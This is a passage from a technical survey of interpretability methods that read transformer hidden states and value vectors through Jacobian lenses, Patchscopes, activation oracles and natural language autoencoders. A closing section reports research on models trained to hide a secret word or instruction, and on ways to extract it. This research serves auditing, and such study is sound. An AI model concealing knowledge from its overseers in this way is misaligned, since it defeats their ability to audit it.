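Despite the theorem, the Jacobian lens isn't equivalent to the tuned lens. The theorem treats the final state as a function of one hidden state, but in a transformer the final state also depends on the hidden states at other positions. If "Jordan" at one position tends to occur with "NBA" at another, a map fitted to the "Jordan" state alone will pick up some of the effect of "NBA". The derivative leaves that out because it holds the other positions fixed. The tuned lens also adds a constant vector, which the Jacobian lens lacks, and minimises a different error.

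Yan and colleagues also measured the squared size of the derivative for each pair of positions and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total, so a minority of cases dominates the "average over contexts". Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its close neighbours, and others involve a few special positions that affect many later ones or respond to many earlier ones. Keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest derivatives made the lens considerably better at recovering intermediate concepts. The researchers also tried to separate predictions of nearby words from more lasting concepts by removing or isolating the pairs that link a position to itself, but the lens got better or worse at both together.

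### Reading feed-forward features through later layers

For a value vector $v_i$ in layer $\ell$, one can replace the plain score $v_i\cdot u_y$ with $(J_\ell v_i)\cdot u_y$. This estimates how the vector would affect present and later words after the remaining layers have processed it. Gurnee and colleagues don't test how well the resulting word lists describe individual value vectors, but one of their measurements suggests caution. They fed single directions into the next feed-forward sublayer and compared the size of its outputs with those for random directions. In the middle layers, token directions from the lens produced outputs up to about ten times as large. The value vectors of the preceding layer's neurons produced outputs no larger than random directions did.

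So individual value vectors don't usually line up with the directions that later feed-forward sublayers respond to most strongly. The measurement is approximate, because on real text the sublayer receives the rest of the hidden state too. It also captures only the size of the response, so a sublayer that erased a direction could score as highly as one that amplified it.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, apply derivatives to individual features, mainly those of sparse autoencoders. They treat a feature's input weights as a key and its output weights as a value vector, as in the memory view, and read each with a separate calculation. For the value vector, they multiply by the derivatives of all the later sublayers:

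$$s_{\text{value}} = W_U^\top\left[\prod_{k>\ell}(I+J^k)\right]v_i.$$

Here $J^k$ is the derivative of what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. Plain projection keeps only the $I$ from every bracket. Lee and colleagues use automatic differentiation to carry a single vector through the layers in one pass, so they don't have to build these matrices. The Jacobian lens takes many more passes to fit but can then be applied to any number of vectors.

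To interpret the key $k_i$, they carry it backwards through the derivatives of the earlier layers to the input and look for the token that would most increase the feature's activation if it replaced the current one. The feature then has one list of words for what activates it and another for what it promotes.

They compare both lists, of 25 tokens each, with the model's behaviour. For the input score, they take the tokens that most strongly activate the feature in real sentences and calculate the share that appear in the key's list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that", take the 25 tokens that rise most in the model's ranking, and calculate the share that appear in the value vector's list.

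| Features tested | Input score, plain projection | Input score, Query Lens | Output score, plain projection | Output score, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B, sparse autoencoder | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, sparse autoencoder | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, transcoder | 0.7% | 14.6% | 1.8% | 4.6% |
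| Qwen-3-4B, transcoder | 5.2% | 11.1% | 1.3% | 6.9% |

The transcoder rows are the most relevant to feed-forward layers, because a transcoder's value vectors add up to an estimate of the sublayer's output. Plain projection does very badly on these rows, and using derivatives improves the scores several times over for the two larger models. But even the improved lists contain fewer than two of the 25 tokens that the feature promotes. All these features belong to networks added to the model, so the scores for the model's own neurons could differ.

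The scores may be low partly because no single list of tokens could do well. Lee and colleagues also tried amplifying features on a sample of ordinary text and listing the tokens whose logits rose most. In GPT-2 Small, this list scored at most 13.6%, even though it came from running the model. The tokens a feature promotes in one set of texts are therefore a poor guide to those it promotes in another. The low scores may also reflect noise in how the test picks the 25 promoted tokens, since a rare token can rise far in the ranking while remaining very unlikely.

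The tuned lens didn't help with individual features either. Its output score in GPT-2 Small was 12.0%, slightly below that of plain projection. Lee and colleagues point out that the lens is trained on whole hidden states, which combine many features, so it may not work on one feature alone.

### What the average hides

In the two-token example, suppose the total effect of $v$ is (2, 1) in half of all contexts and (0, 3) in the others. The average derivative gives (1, 2), which puts B ahead of A. That order is wrong in the first half of the contexts, and both values are off by 1 in every context.

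Opposite effects can also cancel completely. If a later layer turns a vector into a push towards "he" in some contexts and an equal push away from it in others, the average shows no effect on "he", even though the vector could have a strong effect in every context.

Lee and colleagues measure how much a feature's effect varies. If $g$ is the vector that results from carrying a feature through the later layers in one context, and $\mu$ is its average over contexts, the relative variance is

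$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|g-\mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2}.$$

The relative variance is 0 if the effect is the same everywhere and 1 if the effects average to zero. In the example, the average effect has a squared length of 5 and the two effects have squared lengths of 5 and 9, so the relative variance is 2/7, or about 0.29. It is often much higher for sparse autoencoder features in the 26-layer Gemma-3-1B.

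| Layer | Relative variance | Output score, plain projection | Output score, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 0.71 | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 0.51 | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 0.20 | 18.3% | 15.6% |

At layer 7, the average accounts for only 11% of the effect's mean squared size. Derivatives still improve the word list there, because plain projection misses almost everything. At layer 22, later layers have little effect, and the variation in their response makes the derivative-based list worse than plain projection. Lee and colleagues also tried counting only paths that pass through at most one later sublayer. This did at least as well as the full version in all four layers and varied less between contexts. Plain projection is therefore probably better for reading value vectors near the output, but none of these lists is reliable in early layers.

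### Exact maps for a single input

Analysing one text at a time, instead of averaging over many, avoids the problem of differing contexts. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how to rewrite a whole model as a linear map that reproduces its output for one particular text. The method runs the model on the text, then treats three sets of values as constants: the normalisation scales, the attention weights, and the gate values in the feed-forward sublayers. In a SwiGLU neuron, for example, fixing the Swish factor makes the coefficient a linear function of $x$.

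With these values fixed, and in models without bias terms, everything that remains is linear. The final hidden state is then an exact sum of one matrix per input token, multiplied by that token's vector:

$$h_L = \sum_t A_t\,x_t.$$

Golden tested this on models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. At standard numerical precision, the sum matched the model's final state with a relative error of about one in a million. Multiplying the same input vectors by the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions of these matrices read as likely next words, such as "most" and "one", and some as words about bridges and the local area.

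The same approach could extend direct logit attribution through the later layers. With all the gates and attention weights fixed, each value vector's contribution would pass through those layers linearly, and the contributions would add up to the model's logits. But the matrices are valid for only one text. Changing a single token means recalculating them, so they can't show what a value vector does in general.

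They don't predict the effect of removing a vector, either. In a simplified gated neuron whose gate and input both equal $x$, the coefficient is $x^2$. If two earlier components contribute 1 and 2, so that $x = 3$, the coefficient is 9. How much of the 9 comes from each component?

| Method | Component that adds 1 | Component that adds 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate fixed at 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Derivative, multiplied by the component's size | 6 | 12 | 18 |
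| Drop in the coefficient when the component is removed | 5 | 8 | 13 |

Fixing the gate gives contributions that add up correctly, but it ignores the components' effect on the gate. The derivative includes that effect and is accurate for very small changes, but it overstates the result of removing a whole component. Only an ablation gives the figures in the last row, and for a value vector in a real model, the ablation has to be run on each text of interest.

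## Having a language model describe the vector

All the lenses so far turn a vector into a ranked list of tokens or token-based features. A language model can instead describe a vector in sentences if we insert the vector into a prompt that asks for a description. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) do this with an ordinary model and no extra training. Later methods train a copy of the model to write the descriptions.

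### One insertion, step by step

In one experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues looked at how Vicuna-13B, a chat model based on Llama, processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales":

1. Run the model on the name and save the hidden state at its last token at some layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists a few other names, each followed by a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x".
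3. Run the model on this second prompt and, at the same layer, replace the hidden state of "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run and have the model continue the text.

The model then describes the inserted state as if it were the next name on the list. With a state from layer 1 or 2, it wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". With one from layer 5, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with one from layer 6, it named Diana. The early layers seem to combine the words of the name gradually, starting with the last one. A list of single tokens could hardly distinguish a title from the person who holds it, and plain projection gives mostly noise in these layers. Across 400 well-known and obscure names, the descriptions grew more similar to Wikipedia's over roughly the first five layers.

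The logit lens is a special case of this procedure, in which the saved state goes straight into the last layer.

SelfIE works much like Patchscopes, but its prompt asks the model to summarise a message, and the inserted vector takes the place of the message. Models tend to keep writing once they have named something, so Chen, Vondrick and Mao score how much each word $t_i$ of the description depends on the inserted vector $h$:

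$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

Here $I$ is the prompt and $t_{<i}$ is the description so far. If the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the mountain's name should score high. The rest may score low, because the model would probably have written it after "Mount Everest" even without the vector.

### Accuracy compared with other decoders

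To compare Patchscopes with vocabulary projection, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used prompts such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and inserted a hidden state at the question mark. They counted how often the result matched the token the model went on to predict from the original text. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, Patchscopes beat both the logit lens and a fitted affine map from layer 10 up, by as much as 98% in layers 18 to 22. (They call this map a tuned lens, but unlike Belrose and colleagues, they fitted it to the final hidden state.) Below layer 10, Patchscopes did no better than the logit lens, and the affine map did slightly better. So in early layers, Patchscopes is better at describing names but not at predicting the next token.

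Prompts can also ask about relations. In "The largest city in x", for example, the state inserted at x could come from the end of "United States". On 12 tasks of this kind in GPT-J, Patchscopes clearly beat a trained classifier on six. Its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive was 48%, against the classifier's 5%. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried inserting the state at every layer and counted a success if any attempt produced the answer within 20 tokens. The classifier made only one prediction per example, and for half the tasks it had fewer than 40 training examples.

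Chen, Vondrick and Mao tested how well SelfIE could identify the state of objects in a text-based game. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, about as accurate as a linear classifier trained on 100 examples. The prompt offered two options, so guessing would be right about half the time.

### Training a model to describe vectors

An ordinary model is not trained to read inserted vectors, and Barez and colleagues warn that inserting one can put the model in an abnormal state and distort what it reports. LatentQA addresses this by training the describing model on hidden states paired with questions and answers. In one example from Barez and colleagues, the hidden state comes from an instruction to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", the question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the correct answer mentions self-assured victory.

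Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. Some ask about a model's instructions and some are yes-or-no questions about a text. Others ask for up to 20 tokens before or after the position of the hidden state. A prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one vector for each of the first two question marks. If $h$ is the placeholder's hidden state after the second layer and $v$ is the vector to insert, the new state is

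$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

If $h$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and inserting $v = (2, 0)$ gives (8, 4). Inserting (20, 0) gives the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of a vector but not its length.

### Where the answer comes from

The main doubt about all these methods is that the describing model can add knowledge of its own. It can answer "New York City" from a hidden state that carries only "United States". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that layers after the insertion can add information. Their feed-forward sublayers may retrieve facts about a name, so Diana's dates of birth and death in the layer 6 description could have come from later layers of the second run. The relevancy score doesn't solve this problem. "New York City" would score high because the model gets the country only from the vector.

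Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with a baseline in which an ordinary model received the original text instead of the hidden states. They used six tasks from earlier evaluations, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

| Method | Average accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Average accuracy, Ministral-8B |
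|---|---|---|
| Describer trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model given only the text | 64% | 68% |

The describers did get some information from the hidden states. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral describer on Llama's hidden states, it was right at most 20% of the time on any task, so the questions alone didn't reveal the answers. But the tasks can't show whether a describer extracted more than the name in the text. In another control, a separate model reconstructed the text from the hidden states, and an ordinary model answered from the reconstruction. This method's average accuracy was also about 64%.

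A stricter test uses facts that the model being described has learned but the describer hasn't. Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of made-up people with invented countries, foods and sports. The describers got none of these attributes right. An easier version used real attributes that fitted the names' likely backgrounds, and the trained describer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%, which suggests that most of its correct answers had been guesses based on the names.

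They also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts only to the describing model. It gave the answer it had been taught 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the attribute and method, although the model whose hidden states it was reading had never learned these facts. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But even a wrong guess from that list would come from the describing model's own training.

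Activation oracles do somewhat better. In Karvonen and colleagues' own version of the shuffled test, their oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained models. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles hadn't learned these facts, so at least some of the information must have come from the hidden states. But the open models answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly, so an oracle's failure to mention a fact is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

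*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong and confidently make things up when pressed for detail. It attributes many apparent successes to the oracles paraphrasing nearby text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) partly addresses these problems by using better conversational data, taking vectors from several layers and inserting them more strongly.

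### Descriptions that have to rebuild the vector

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a describer without any questions or answers. One copy of the model turns a hidden state $h$ into a written description, and another turns the description back into a vector $\hat h$. Training reduces the average of $\|h-\hat h\|^2$. Both copies first learn from summaries of the text that produced each hidden state. The rebuilt vectors then typically account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the hidden states, and further training raises this to 60% to 80%.

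A description that allows this much of the vector to be rebuilt can't be pure invention, but parts of it can still be false. When a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king the text doesn't mention. Training may encourage this if naming a king brings the rebuilt vector closer to the original. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that as training goes on, the descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also include more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that long training can lower some scores on auditing tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

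They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors and added the difference to the model's hidden state. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

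This is good evidence that the hidden state at the line break influences the rhyme, and that the description was right about the rabbit. It doesn't test the rest of the description. A useful control would be to edit a detail known to be false. If that changed the output just as predictably, the test couldn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Descriptions and word lists are easier to score when researchers know what the model should contain. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to hint at a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever writing it. The word didn't appear in the training data. They trained other models to act on the user's gender, or on an encoded instruction, without revealing it. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from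 a single exchange, with or without help from an interpretability method.

When the models were answering ordinary prompts, tokens from the logit lens and features from sparse autoencoders made the guesses more accurate in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same methods to the original models, which hadn't learned the secrets. There, the guesses improved only for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode, and sometimes they got worse. This is strong evidence that the word lists reflected the secrets and weren't merely plausible.

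But when someone asked for the secret word directly, almost nothing recovered it. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a request without using the word internally, so its hidden states may not contain it. In an earlier draft, the interpretability methods did unrealistically well on this task because training on the game alone had biased the hidden states towards the secret. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated text to the training data.

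Karvonen and colleagues tried activation oracles on the direct requests. The oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best interpretability baseline, which used the logit lens. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The comparison gives the oracle an advantage because it gave its own answer, while the baseline relied on a small model to guess the word from a list of tokens. Methods that don't use the model's internals can also work well. Starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" revealed the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time.

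An oracle can also score well by favouring common words, so its success rate means little without a check for false positives. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how often each secret word appeared in descriptions of models with a different secret word. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of these descriptions, though false positives were rare for most other words.

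An oracle's answers don't normally come with a confidence estimate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that the best way to estimate confidence in a free-text answer is to sample 20 answers and measure how well they agree. But agreement alone wouldn't reveal a bias toward answering "book", because the oracle would give that answer consistently.

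### Single value vectors

None of these studies tested a describer on the value vector of a single feed-forward neuron. They mostly used hidden states or differences between them. The closest case is the feature vectors of sparse autoencoders, which activation oracles can also take as input. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding the interpretation of these features to the training, but left it out because the results were mixed. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes training a model to describe what happens between one layer and a later one. Even if this works, the model would describe the layers' combined effect, not each neuron's contribution.

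A value vector is harder for a language model to describe than a hidden state. It is normally one of hundreds of vectors added together, so on its own it may not resemble anything the describing model was trained on. Activation oracles also rescale the vectors they receive, which would discard the value vector's length, the property that matters most for an entropy neuron. In gated models, a researcher would have to insert both the vector and its negative, because the model being studied sometimes subtracts the vector.

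A fair test would include random vectors and check whether people can match descriptions to the right neurons. It could also use a control from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which keeps a list of candidate phrases fixed, swaps the hidden state, and checks whether the ranking changes. The descriptions would also have to predict what happens when someone ablates the neuron. Until someone runs such a test, a word list is the safer way to read a value vector, because it is at least exact about the direct effect for a given normalisation scale, while a fluent description isn't guaranteed to be.
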